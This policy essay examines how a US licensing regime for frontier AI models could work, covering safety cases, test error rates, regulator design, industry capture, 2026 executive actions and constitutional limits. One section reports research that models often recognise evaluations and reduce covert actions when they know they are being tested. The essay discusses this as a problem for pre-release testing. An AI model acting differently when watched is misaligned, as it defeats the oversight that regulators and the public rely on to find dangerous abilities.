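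An approval would list the permitted uses, and any other use would be illegal. It could require outside monitoring or an emergency shutdown procedure. Once the model was on sale, Larkfield and the agency would keep testing it with the newest methods for drawing out hidden abilities, and Larkfield would report harmful incidents and near misses. Inspectors would check that the promised safeguards were still running. The approval would not need regular renewal, because newer models tend to displace older ones quickly. *Certified Safe* accepts that a first version of the system might leave out approval before training and add it once models become more attractive to thieves.

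### Rules, principles and the safety case

The hardest document to write would be the certification basis, the list of requirements the model must meet. Aviation requirements can be exact. Emergency lights, for example, must stay bright enough for at least 10 minutes after an emergency landing, which an engineer can check with a timer. *Certified Safe* offers no comparable list for AI and rates writing one as among the most serious obstacles to its own plan. Exact requirements may omit the danger that matters, but a general requirement that the model be safe gives the developer little idea of what to prove.

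Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, recommend starting with broad principles, closely supervising how developers meet them, and moving toward specific rules as knowledge improves. They assume that regulators can judge whether a company's safety work is adequate before they know enough to write detailed instructions. This seems plausible, since a reader can often find a flaw in an argument she could not have written. But the approach requires capable regulators from the start, and Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators now have limited expertise and information, so they call for urgently building up the agencies.

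The FRONTIER Act would require a very large developer to take precautions good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Private verifiers would apply this test, and no release would depend on the result. The test is sensible in the abstract, but somebody has to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened, and a developer that expects enormous benefits could use the test to justify an enormous risk.

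Where a requirement is broad, the developer would meet it with a safety case. This is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers write safety cases for submarines, railways and air traffic control. The developer would divide the main claim into smaller claims until each one rests on something a reviewer can check.

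Larkfield's main claim might be that selling access to its model will not lead to a successful attack on a power station. Its January tests suggest that the model could help with such an attack, so rather than claim that the model lacks this ability, Larkfield would have to argue that its safeguards stop customers from using it, that its staff would notice and close an account that got around the safeguards, and that thieves could not steal the weights. Each claim would need its own evidence, such as the results of a month-long attempt by hired experts to defeat the safeguards.

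The safety case format makes a weak argument easier to see, because the reviewer knows which evidence supports each claim, but it does not guarantee that the list of claims is complete. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) proposes giving each claim a probability and combining these into one for the whole case. If a case depended on five independent claims, each 99 percent likely to be true, the chance that all five were true would be about 95 percent. A 5 percent chance of error may be acceptable for a harm that is easy to repair, but it is far too high for a catastrophe. The true chance of error could be higher, because one attacker might defeat several safeguards in the same way.

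### Drugs, aircraft and reactors

The AI proposals borrow from drug regulation the principle that the seller must produce the evidence. Congress adopted it in 1938, after a liquid antibiotic containing a chemical used in antifreeze killed more than 100 people. The manufacturer had tested the product only for flavor, appearance and fragrance. Similarly, a Chinese chatbot can pass its question bank without being tested on cyberattacks.

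*An FDA for AI?* (2024), by Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and Carson Ezell, examines the comparison and finds one real similarity in the incentives. A drug company earns most from its newest products, so it has good reason to keep the trust of the agency that will judge the next one. AI developers are in much the same position because their models quickly go out of date. *Certified Safe* adopts this argument but concedes that it works less well for aircraft. Boeing, which could sell one design for decades, concealed problems with the 737 MAX while the FAA was certifying it.

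Carpenter and Ezell find several weak points in the comparison between AI models and drugs, starting with the product itself. A pill has a fixed formula, but developers keep changing their models, and other companies build new products on top of them. Responsibility is then split among the firms that trained, adapted and sold the model. Harm may also spread from one AI system to others, whereas one patient's bad reaction to a pill does not make the next patient's pill more dangerous.

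Carpenter and Ezell's deepest objection concerns uncertainty. Drug approval depends on what they call "large samples and well-defined risks." A trial can give a drug to thousands of patients and count the heart attacks, and the agency can compare the result with decades of records. Nobody has a comparable record of catastrophes caused by AI models, so regulators cannot calculate a rate. Regulators may also assume that the worst future harm will resemble the worst they have already seen. Hadfield argues that a drug company can consult established science on which risks to look for and how to analyze a trial, while attempts to break an AI model's safeguards remain largely improvised. These objections suggest that copying the FDA's procedures now would give AI approvals more authority than the evidence supports. They do not rule out approval, and Carpenter and Ezell think that better tests and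 experience with other kinds of AI regulation could meet some of them.

Aircraft certification contributes the step-by-step structure and a way of handling novelty. When a design has unusual features, the FAA adds special conditions to its standard requirements. The Airbus A380 had 32. An AI model, however, might need a special condition for almost everything that matters, because nobody can yet work out everything it will do from its weights, the way engineers can calculate how a wing will bend.

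*Certified Safe* also praises the results of aircraft certification, citing a count of only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010. That count excludes the two 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia, which killed 346 people in an aircraft the FAA had certified, and predates the January 2025 collision over Washington, which killed 67. Flying is still very safe, but partly because of pilot training, air traffic control and accident investigation, and an AI licensing agency would have no equivalent of these when it opened.

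Nuclear regulation is the closest match for the scale of harm. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has traditionally licensed a reactor twice, before construction and again before operation, which resembles permission to train followed by permission to release. It reviews the site and the operator as well as the reactor. The comparison is imperfect because physicists understand how a reactor core overheats, and a reactor stays where it is built, whereas a thief can copy a model's weights in hours. Nuclear licensing is also a warning about cost, since critics have long blamed its expense for holding back new reactor designs.

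### What happens when the test makes mistakes

Any gate will block some safe models and pass some dangerous ones. Suppose that 2 percent of the models submitted are dangerous, and that the agency's test catches 80 percent of the dangerous models but also flags 10 percent of the safe ones. These figures are invented, but the arithmetic shows what to expect from a fairly good test of a rare danger. Out of 1,000 models:

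| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test flags the model | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| Test passes the model | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 114 flagged models, or 14 percent, are dangerous. Most flags are false alarms because safe models are so much more common. Of the 886 models that pass, 4 are dangerous, or 0.45 percent, compared with 2 percent of all models before the test. If developers submitted 30 models a year, the agency would stop a dangerous one about every two years, miss one about every eight years, and wrongly flag about three safe ones every year.

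The agency could test the flagged models again before refusing any of them. With a second, independent test of the same quality, 57 percent of the models that failed both would be dangerous. But the agency would catch only 64 percent of the dangerous models, because it would not refuse a model that passed either test. Better evidence could improve both figures, whereas changing the rule for combining the tests usually improves one and worsens the other.

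Whether the gate is worth having depends on what each mistake costs. Let H be the harm from releasing a dangerous model, D the cost of blocking a safe one, and R the cost of the review itself, which every model has to bear. Over 1,000 models, the gate does more good than harm if

16H > 98D + 1,000R.

If blocking a safe model costs $500 million and each review costs $50 million, the right-hand side comes to $99 billion, and the gate is worth its cost if a dangerous model would do more than about $6.2 billion of damage. A harm of $100 billion would far exceed that threshold, but a harm of $1 billion, roughly the point at which property damage starts to count as catastrophic under the FRONTIER Act, would not reach it.

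The result depends on how long the review takes. If it took six months and cost $167 million, the figure from the earlier example of a company waiting for a decision, the harm would have to exceed $13.5 billion to justify the review. The result depends even more on how common dangerous models are. With the original $50 million review, if only 1 model in 500 were dangerous, the harm would have to exceed about $62 billion. Supporters and opponents of licensing can therefore agree about the quality of the tests and still reach opposite conclusions, because one side expects larger or more likely disasters.

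The calculation also assumes that a refusal prevents the harm. If a foreign company released a similar model a month later, most of the benefit would disappear, but the losses from the delay would remain. On the other hand, the calculation allows only approval or refusal. An approval with conditions, such as access for vetted customers only, could avoid much of the harm with a fraction of the losses from a refusal.

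### Whether today's tests are good enough

A test of a dangerous ability is more informative when the model succeeds than when it fails. A model that breaks into a copy of a power station's control system plainly has the ability, but one that fails may still have it, because the testers may have asked the wrong question, given it too little time or lacked a tool that an attacker will have next year. *Certified Safe* therefore calls for testers to try hard to bring out a model's worst-case performance, but it still describes proving that a model meets its requirements as a serious unsolved problem.

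A further difficulty is that some models can tell when they are being tested. Needham, Edkins and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to identify the tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best models at the time, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A simple human baseline scored 0.92. The models did better on transcripts of an AI agent carrying out a task, the kind of test that matters most for assessing the risks of cyberattacks and loss of control.

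A model can behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, trained two OpenAI models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports that the rate of covert actions for one of them, o3, fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. It also found that the models became more likely to recognize the tests, and that this recognition itself reduced covert behavior, so some of the improvement might vanish in ordinary use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that it had become more common for models to tell tests from real use, and warned that dangerous abilities could escape notice before release.

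The nearest precedent is Volkswagen, which installed software in 11 million vehicles that reduced emissions during laboratory tests but not in normal driving. Regulators learned of this from an employee who ignored his supervisors' instructions. An AI model could behave differently during tests without anyone at the company intending it or knowing about it, so there may be no employee who could tell regulators.

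In the calculation above, suppose that the agency caught only 40 percent of dangerous models, rather than 80 percent, because some models recognized the test. About 1.3 percent of approved models would then be dangerous, not much better than the 2 percent with no test, and the harm needed to justify the gate would double to about $12.4 billion. *Certified Safe* suggests that agencies could make up for the missing decades of experience by observing models at length in a closed test environment. That would help with many questions, but a model that recognizes the environment could produce a lot of misleading data. The environment may also leak, as happened in the incidents that preceded OpenAI's appeal to Congress.

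Tests before release are still useful. Daniel Ho of Stanford, quoted in Biometric Update, considers them important but "not enough," and wants the government to collect reports of harm after release as well. An inspector can also check things that do not depend on the model's behavior, such as whether Larkfield stores its weights securely, can shut the model down and has someone watching for misuse at night. A refusal based on a clear demonstration of danger, such as Larkfield's January tests, would be well supported. The weakest decision would be to approve a powerful model unconditionally because its tests found nothing. If the model were open-weight, the agency could not correct a mistaken approval later.

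## The licensing agency and the limits on its discretion

Because tests leave so much to judgment, a licensing statute would give considerable power to whoever runs the agency. An official who can refuse a license can also favor a friendly company, punish a critical one, or delay an application until the model is out of date. Congress can limit these risks through the agency's structure and through binding rules for each decision.

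### Where to put the regulator

Congress could place the regulator inside an existing department, create an independent commission, or let the industry run a body that a government agency supervises.

| | Unit in a department | Independent commission | Supervised industry body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints its leaders | The president, usually with Senate consent | The president and Senate, for fixed terms | Mostly its own board and members |
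| Who pays | Congress | Congress, or developers through fees | Member companies |
| How it hires experts | At civil service pay, unless Congress makes exceptions | Sometimes on its own higher pay scale | At market salaries |
| Who can overrule it | The secretary, the president and the courts | The courts | The supervising agency, then the courts |

A unit within an existing department is the quickest kind of regulator to set up. The FRONTIER Act takes this approach, placing a new Under Secretary in the Commerce Department, which already houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body. The unit would answer to the president through the secretary, so the public would know whom to blame for a bad decision, but a president with a grudge could dictate the result. The unit would also need new legal powers. CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards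 and Technology, which can publish standards but cannot enforce them, as Mark and Scher (2025) note in *Governing AI R&D*, a study of the legal obstacles to restricting AI.

An independent commission has several members with overlapping terms, so a new president cannot fill every seat at once. This limits the president's control only if the president cannot dismiss members early. In 1935 the Supreme Court allowed Congress to forbid dismissal without good cause, but it has narrowed that ruling since 2020. President Trump challenged the protection in March 2025 by dismissing the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). A licensing statute that relied on fixed terms alone would therefore give the commission only weak protection from presidential control.

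The usual example of a supervised industry body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. Brokers who deal with the public must join FINRA and pay its fees, and it can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves most of FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

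On July 14, 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a similar body for frontier AI. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release to be tested for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required for deployment in the United States. The requirement would amount to a license only if the body could block a model that failed the tests.

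Three days later, *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* (Eastland and Cook, Bloomberg) reported that the White House was reviewing a plan of this kind. It said that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan and that the regulator would report to the SEC. The plan was meant to appeal to Wall Street firms worried about cyberattacks and to AI companies that found the government's recent interventions unpredictable. Trump had not yet reviewed it.

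The obvious problem with copying FINRA is that AI developers would fund their own regulator. The Council on Foreign Relations compares companies that fund their own evaluators to the banks that paid for ratings of their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. The small number of AI developers makes the problem worse. FINRA oversees thousands of brokers, so it can risk offending one. If a frontier AI body cost $200 million a year and five developers split the bill equally, each would supply 20 percent of its budget. Compulsory fees would stop a developer from withdrawing its share, but the five could still lobby together for a smaller budget.

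Public members hold a majority on FINRA's board, but the Council on Foreign Relations warns that they can develop conflicts of interest too. The Council recommends that AI companies not fund the writing of safety standards, though they could fund shared testing tools. An AI body would also hold secrets of a kind that FINRA never has, such as detailed findings that a model can attack power stations, which would be valuable to a foreign spy. Steele (2026) argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* that self-regulatory bodies can have a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

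### A commission that licenses and a regulator that inspects

ControlAI, a group that campaigns against building superintelligence, outlines an independent commission in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. The president would nominate the commissioners and choose the chair, the Senate would confirm the commissioners, and neither party could hold more than a bare majority of the seats. Fees from developers could pay for the agency, as drug companies' fees help pay for the FDA. ControlAI accepts that Congress might prefer to keep the agency in the Commerce Department or move it to Energy or Homeland Security. It advises against the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, which face legal limits on dealing with American companies.

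The commission would issue three kinds of license. A developer would need one to train a model using more than 10^25 operations, and would have to submit plans for managing the risks and shutting the system down. A company building a product on a licensed model would need another, and would get it automatically if the product closely resembled one already licensed. Data centers and cloud providers capable of more than 10^17 operations per second would need the third, and would have to track their hardware and identify their customers.

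The data center threshold of 10^17 operations per second is very low. About 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips can reach it, and at that speed they would take more than three years to perform the 10^25 operations that trigger a training license. A low threshold makes it harder to hide a training run by spreading it across small sites, but it would also make the agency oversee many ordinary data centers when it needs its few experts for frontier models.

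ControlAI would give the agency wide discretion. A security board of experts would set the thresholds and could order a shutdown. If the agency considered a model's access to outside systems unsafe, it could also ban that access, even if the systems' owner had authorized it. The proposal includes no deadline for decisions, no duty to explain a refusal and no procedure for appeal. Congress would have to settle these details, which a short policy brief can leave open.

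Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group, gives far more attention to these limits in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law. The blueprint would cover developers that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. One department could do all the regulating, or Congress could divide the work among several.

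The regulator would set minimum standards for each developer's safety framework, and government examiners would check that the framework meets the standards and that the developer follows it. A permanent team would watch each company, as Federal Reserve staff do at the largest banks. Accredited private examiners might later take over some of the checking, but officials would always decide whether a framework was good enough. The blueprint suggests using the special hiring and pay powers of a national laboratory to recruit people who could earn much more at an AI company.

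A developer that meets the standards can release a model without asking permission, so this is not quite a license. But if the developer and the regulator disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, the blueprint would normally halt development or deployment until they resolve the dispute. If Larkfield insisted that its safeguards would stop customers from attacking power stations, and the examiners doubted it, Larkfield would have to wait, much as it would under a license. The difference is that the examiners would have to object, whereas a licensing agency could block the model by doing nothing.

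The blueprint restricts the regulator in other ways. Congress would write the categories of risk into the statute, and officials could add categories but not remove any. They could relax a technical requirement if safety research justified it, but not reduce the margin of safety. An emergency order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The whole system would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

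### Capture by the industry

Many of these restrictions are meant to prevent capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees. *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account by the economist George Stigler, argues that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. A rule that raises prices slightly may earn each company in the industry millions, but it costs each customer only a few dollars, too little to make lobbying worthwhile. The companies therefore organize to lobby for such rules, and most customers do not notice.

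Stigler thought established firms particularly value control over who may enter their market, which a license provides. One of his examples was the weight limits American states placed on trucks in the early 1930s. Limits tended to be looser in states where farmers owned many trucks and stricter where railroads had more to lose from short-distance competition. States said the limits protected roads, and road quality did matter, but so did the interests of these groups.

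Applied to AI, the theory predicts a license that OpenAI and its main rivals can obtain easily and that newcomers cannot. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has similarly warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that would serve as a "moat" against competitors, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

Later writers mostly limited Stigler's theory rather than rejecting it. Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, argued in 1976 that politicians also need consumers' votes, so they rarely give an industry everything it wants. Congress then deregulated airlines in 1978 and trucking in 1980, over the objections of most of the companies that benefited from the old rules. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter, who later examined the comparison between AI and drug approval, and the historian David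 Moss argued that capture is a matter of degree. They called an agency strongly captured if the public would be better off without its rules, and weakly captured if industry influence makes the rules worse but they still do more good than harm. They also asked for better evidence before anyone calls an agency captured, since a decision that pleases an industry may be correct.

This reply seems right. Inevitable capture would be a good reason to have no licensing agency, but if capture varies, Congress can try to reduce it. Under the blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation, developers' payments to private examiners would pass through a fund that the regulator controls, and no examiner could depend too heavily on one developer. Examiners would rotate among companies, and the law would restrict their moves between regulating a company and working for it. The rule against lowering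 safety margins would also protect the standards from later officials who are friendlier to developers.

These safeguards have drawbacks. Many of the people who can test a frontier model well have worked at a frontier developer or hope to, so strict limits on changing jobs could leave the agency with staff whom developers easily outargue. The nine-year expiry date would let Congress close a captured agency, but the industry would also know in advance when it could end the regulation by blocking a single bill.

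### The events of 2026

Stigler worried about regulators who serve the industry. Critics got a different reason to worry in 2026, when the administration controlled the release of several models without a licensing statute.

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual skill at breaking into computer systems. Some officials then compared their planned oversight to an "FDA for AI" (Tech Policy Press, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Trump was due to sign an order on May 21 but postponed it, reportedly after calls from industry leaders and David Sacks, his former AI adviser (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer shared it with other trusted partners. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, and the final order allowed 30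 (BGR, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*).

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2. It directs officials to develop secret tests of AI models' cyber abilities and the head of the National Security Agency to decide which models count as "covered frontier models." Developers may then give the government early access and work with it to choose the trusted partners that receive the model next. The stated purpose is to strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure. For example, a power company with early access can find and fix its own weaknesses before attackers have the same model. Section 3(c) bars reading these provisions as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement."

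Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Under export law, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner in California can count as exporting it to that person's country. Anthropic could not reliably tell foreign users from Americans, according to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026) called the ban the government's most significant step yet to restrict advanced models.

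EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) attributes the directive to concerns about the models' security capabilities. Anthropic objected to the directive but did not object to government having the power to block a release. It wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." A small group of approved cyber defenders regained access to Mythos first, and the suspension ended on June 30.

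OpenAI had meanwhile planned an open launch for GPT-5.6, but on June 26 it gave the model only to a small group of partners, after telling the government who they were. Altman wrote that the government had asked for this limit, which he called "bad news." On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, recounts this sequence and adds that officials reportedly completed the voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it. Companies therefore had no public text explaining a process that could affect their releases.

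In the autumn the administration emphasized industry self-regulation more. On September 29 the leaders of several AI companies signed a White House accord, promising internal controls, outside audits and a board committee to review the results. Baker Botts notes that the accord has no formal means of enforcement. On October 4 Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI). WBOI's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reports that Clayton had earlier rejected calls to pause AI development. Clayton is a former chairman of the SEC, which supervises FINRA.

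The force has 120 days to make recommendations, until about the beginning of February 2027. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that officials said the force will leave the industry chiefly responsible for managing risks. The article adds that a government agency could later take over the force's functions. At its first meeting, the force asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biological risks and control of models, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). Clayton told an interviewer that the public wants government to be the "cop on the beat." The force is considering mandatory incident reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, but none of these steps yet amounts to a licensing agency.

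### Whether the government was already licensing models

The Center for American Progress argues that the government's steps together amounted to a licensing system, though no single step did. Americans for Responsible Innovation also describes the June actions as de facto licensing in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. The law firm Ropes & Gray is more restrained in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), which calls the order "voluntary in form" but notes that it creates secret NSA benchmarks and a government-managed review period.

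The charge fits Anthropic's case better than OpenAI's. The directive made it illegal for Anthropic to serve foreign customers without permission, and since Anthropic had no reliable way to exclude them, it couldn't serve anyone. OpenAI agreed to a request, and no published order made a wider launch illegal. But it agreed two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic, so it had good reason to think refusing would harm it.

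Reddy explains how the order could put pressure on developers. Because the benchmark is secret, a developer can find out whether the government considers its model covered only by taking part. The government also helps choose who gets early access, which makes cooperation commercially valuable. Reddy considers the possibility that companies would ignore a voluntary system, but thinks recent events make this unlikely. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written for members of Congress a month after the order, gives that risk more weight, noting that a developer could decline to take part or the government could define covered models too narrowly.

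There is a reasonable defense of the June directive. If officials had good evidence that a model already on sale could help a foreign government attack American networks, they could hardly wait for Congress to pass a law, and export controls were a tool they already had. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. It objects mainly to the secrecy and the lack of checks. The administration had been fighting Anthropic since February over military use of its models, so outsiders could not tell whether officials were responding to a danger or punishing a critic.

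According to Eastland and Cook, both Anthropic and OpenAI considered the government's actions excessive for the safety problems that officials had identified. The form of the directive gives some support to this view, because a rule based on nationality does not restrict American criminals. But officials may have had evidence that they could not publish. Without published reasons, it is hard to judge whether the directive was a sensible precaution or a mistake.

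### What a statute could require

A licensing statute could keep the government's power to stop a dangerous model while making its decisions easier to predict and challenge. To do this, it would have to set criteria and deadlines for licensing decisions, require the agency to give reasons, and allow appeals.

If the criteria were published, Larkfield would know what it had to show before spending money on training. The agency could publish the standard, for example that ordinary customers must not be able to use the model to disable a power station, and keep the test questions confidential. The government has a fair reason to keep some details secret, since a developer could train its model to pass a known test and an attacker could learn which abilities officials fear most. Under Executive Order 14409, however, the benchmark itself is secret, and the order leaves the threshold for a covered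 model to officials without defining the term further.

The agency needs a deadline because delay can do as much damage as refusal. The 30 days in the order limit how long the government has access to a model before other partners get it, and do not require officials to make a decision. Congress would also have to specify what happens when the agency misses a deadline. Merger law lets companies complete many deals after a 30-day wait unless the government asks for more information or goes to court. The same rule for AI would protect developers from a slow agency, but an understaffed agency might let a dangerous model through because it had not finished testing it. It may be better to treat a missed deadline as a refusal that the developer can immediately challenge in court.

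If the agency had to give written reasons for each decision, a developer could correct the problem and a court could check whether the agency had followed its own criteria. Favoritism would also be harder to hide. The Center for American Progress imagines a government that secretly gives one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or approves the model of a company in which the president's family has invested while holding back a rival's. The agency could still be biased, but it would have to give reasons consistent with its earlier decisions.

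An appeal does little for a company unless a court rules quickly. OpenAI's limited launch and the reported clearance were 12 days apart, and few courts would have ruled in that time. Executive Order 14409 gives companies no right to sue if officials break its terms. Companies have little more recourse under export controls, because Congress exempted most decisions under the main export-control statute from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that companies normally use to challenge an agency. A company can still bring constitutional claims, but it usually can't challenge a decision just for being unreasonable.

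Anthropic's draft bill, which its representatives took to lawmakers in October, would rely much more on the courts. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model, and that no other part of the government could suspend one. The risk would have to be imminent and involve either more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. These limits would prevent a repeat of the June directive. They would also put the burden on the government, whereas a license puts it on the developer.

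### Whether a license would restrict speech

Under the First Amendment, courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterward. A licensing requirement would bar developers from releasing a model until they had a license, so a developer could challenge it as a prior restraint if the model or its output counts as speech.

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the training code that engineers write and discuss, but not a model's weights. The weights are billions of numbers that serve as instructions to a machine, and people don't use them to communicate ideas. The closest precedent also involved export controls. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the State Department told him he needed a license. A trial court ruled that his source code was speech.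 In 1999 a panel of appeals judges agreed that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint, but limited its decision to source code, which programmers can read. The appeals court later withdrew the opinion, so it is not binding, and the Supreme Court has never settled how far software is speech.

A developer could argue instead that a license restricts what the model writes. Mark and Scher think courts would probably protect this text as the speech of the person using the model, and they note that people also have a right to receive information. In a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, however, a federal judge in Florida declined in May 2025 to treat a chatbot's output as speech. That was one trial court's preliminary ruling, so Congress would be wise to assume that the First Amendment applies.

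Even then, a license could survive, because courts are more tolerant of a general licensing system with proper safeguards than of a government attempt to stop a particular publication. In the second kind of case, such as the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government has to show something close to immediate and irreparable harm. The safeguards Mark and Scher list are clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court and a burden on the government to justify refusal. A statute with published criteria, deadlines and appeals would meet most of this list.

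Supporters of licensing want the developer to prove that a model is safe, but in a 1965 film censorship case the Supreme Court put the burden of proof on the censor, who must show that a film is unprotected. If courts applied that rule to AI, an agency could not refuse Larkfield a license merely because the evidence was inconclusive. But courts could decline to apply it. In a 1990 case on licenses for adult businesses, the lead opinion did not place that burden on the city, because officials were not judging the content of particular works. And a licensing rule that ignores content, such as a permit requirement for large gatherings in a park, may not need these special safeguards.

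Much therefore depends on whether a court thinks the license regulates speech or conduct. Testing whether an AI agent can break into a network looks like regulating conduct. A rule against explaining how to make a biological weapon restricts information, and the government would have to show that the rule was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Mark and Scher believe it could, citing *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). In that case the Supreme Court let the government forbid training and advice to terrorist groups, even on peaceful ways of settling disputes, without proof that an attack was imminent.

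Opponents can reply that the line between speech and conduct is unusually hard to draw for a system that acts by producing text. Safety training to pass a government test might also make a model more cautious about politics or medicine, without anyone openly ordering censorship. The Center for American Progress fears that officials could secretly demand changes to a model's views as a condition of release. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court struck down a system in which a state commission with no power to ban books used veiled threats to stop distributors from selling certain titles. Calling a review voluntary would therefore not protect it if officials used it to suppress speech.

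Mark and Scher favor approval rules as policy, so they are not neutral judges of whether courts would uphold them. Still, their conclusion that courts would probably accept a carefully written license seems reasonable for a hosted model with a dangerous cyber ability. The case is weaker for a license that covers publishing research, which is much closer to ordinary speech. Open weights fall in between, since people download them both to run the model and to study how it works.

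### How much Congress can leave to the agency

Courts have become less willing to let agencies find large new powers in old statutes. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a "major question", meaning one of great economic or political importance. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), it told judges to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reading. Mark and Scher have no doubt that AI licensing would count as a major question. They conclude that a president could not safely build a licensing system on, for example, the Defense Production Act, which is mainly meant to secure supplies for national defense. It would also be risky to base a permanent agency on the argument that courts usually give the executive more room on national security.

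An explicit statute would solve this problem but raise another, because Congress cannot hand over its power to make laws. A company might argue that telling an agency to license "safe" models leaves officials to invent the policy. The Supreme Court has usually rejected such arguments. It requires only that Congress give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and in 2001 it upheld a law that required officials to set air quality standards that protect public health with an adequate margin of safety. In 2025 it rejected a similar challenge to a fund that subsidizes telephone and internet service, though three justices dissented. A statute that named the harms to prevent and the evidence to consider would probably be upheld, and would be safer than a vaguer one if the Court became stricter.

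An industry body would be more exposed to this challenge. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because the expulsion would probably have let a private organization use government power without enough supervision. If a body like FINRA licensed AI models, a government agency would probably need to review a refusal before it took effect, at least where the refusal could ruin the developer. This review would remove some of the speed that makes an industry body attractive.

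Any agency would also have trouble changing its rules fast enough. Mark and Scher write that for an important federal rule, the White House budget office may take 90 days to review the proposal, the public then normally has 30 to 60 days to comment, and the budget office may take another 90 days to review the final version. That adds up to 240 days with a 60-day comment period, or 360 with the 180 days sometimes allowed for complex rules, not counting the time the agency needs to write the rule and answer the comments. By comparison, less than three months passed in 2026 between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos and the limited launch of GPT-5.6.

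Congress could exempt the agency from White House review, and the law already allows rules without public comment in emergencies and on some military or foreign matters. But comments are one of the few chances small companies and outside researchers have to object before a rule binds them, and courts have less to examine when an agency hasn't had to respond to comments. A better compromise might be to put the broad safety standards through the full process and let the agency set detailed conditions in each license, with written reasons that the developer could challenge.

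## Fines, suspension and loss of the license

License conditions achieve little unless the agency can punish a company that breaks them. Suppose Larkfield's license requires staff to monitor its model for misuse at night, and an inspector finds that the company has cut the night shift to save money. The agency could order Larkfield to restore the shift within a week. If Larkfield ignored the order, the agency could fine it for each day of delay, then bar it from offering the model for computer security work, then suspend the model entirely. Finally, the agency could withdraw Larkfield's license, which would end its business in frontier models.

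### Starting with the mildest penalty

The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite gave the standard argument for rising penalties in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). An agency whose only penalty is closing a company will almost never use it, because it is far too harsh for most violations. Companies know this, so the threat doesn't worry them. An agency with a range of penalties can always credibly threaten a slightly harsher one.

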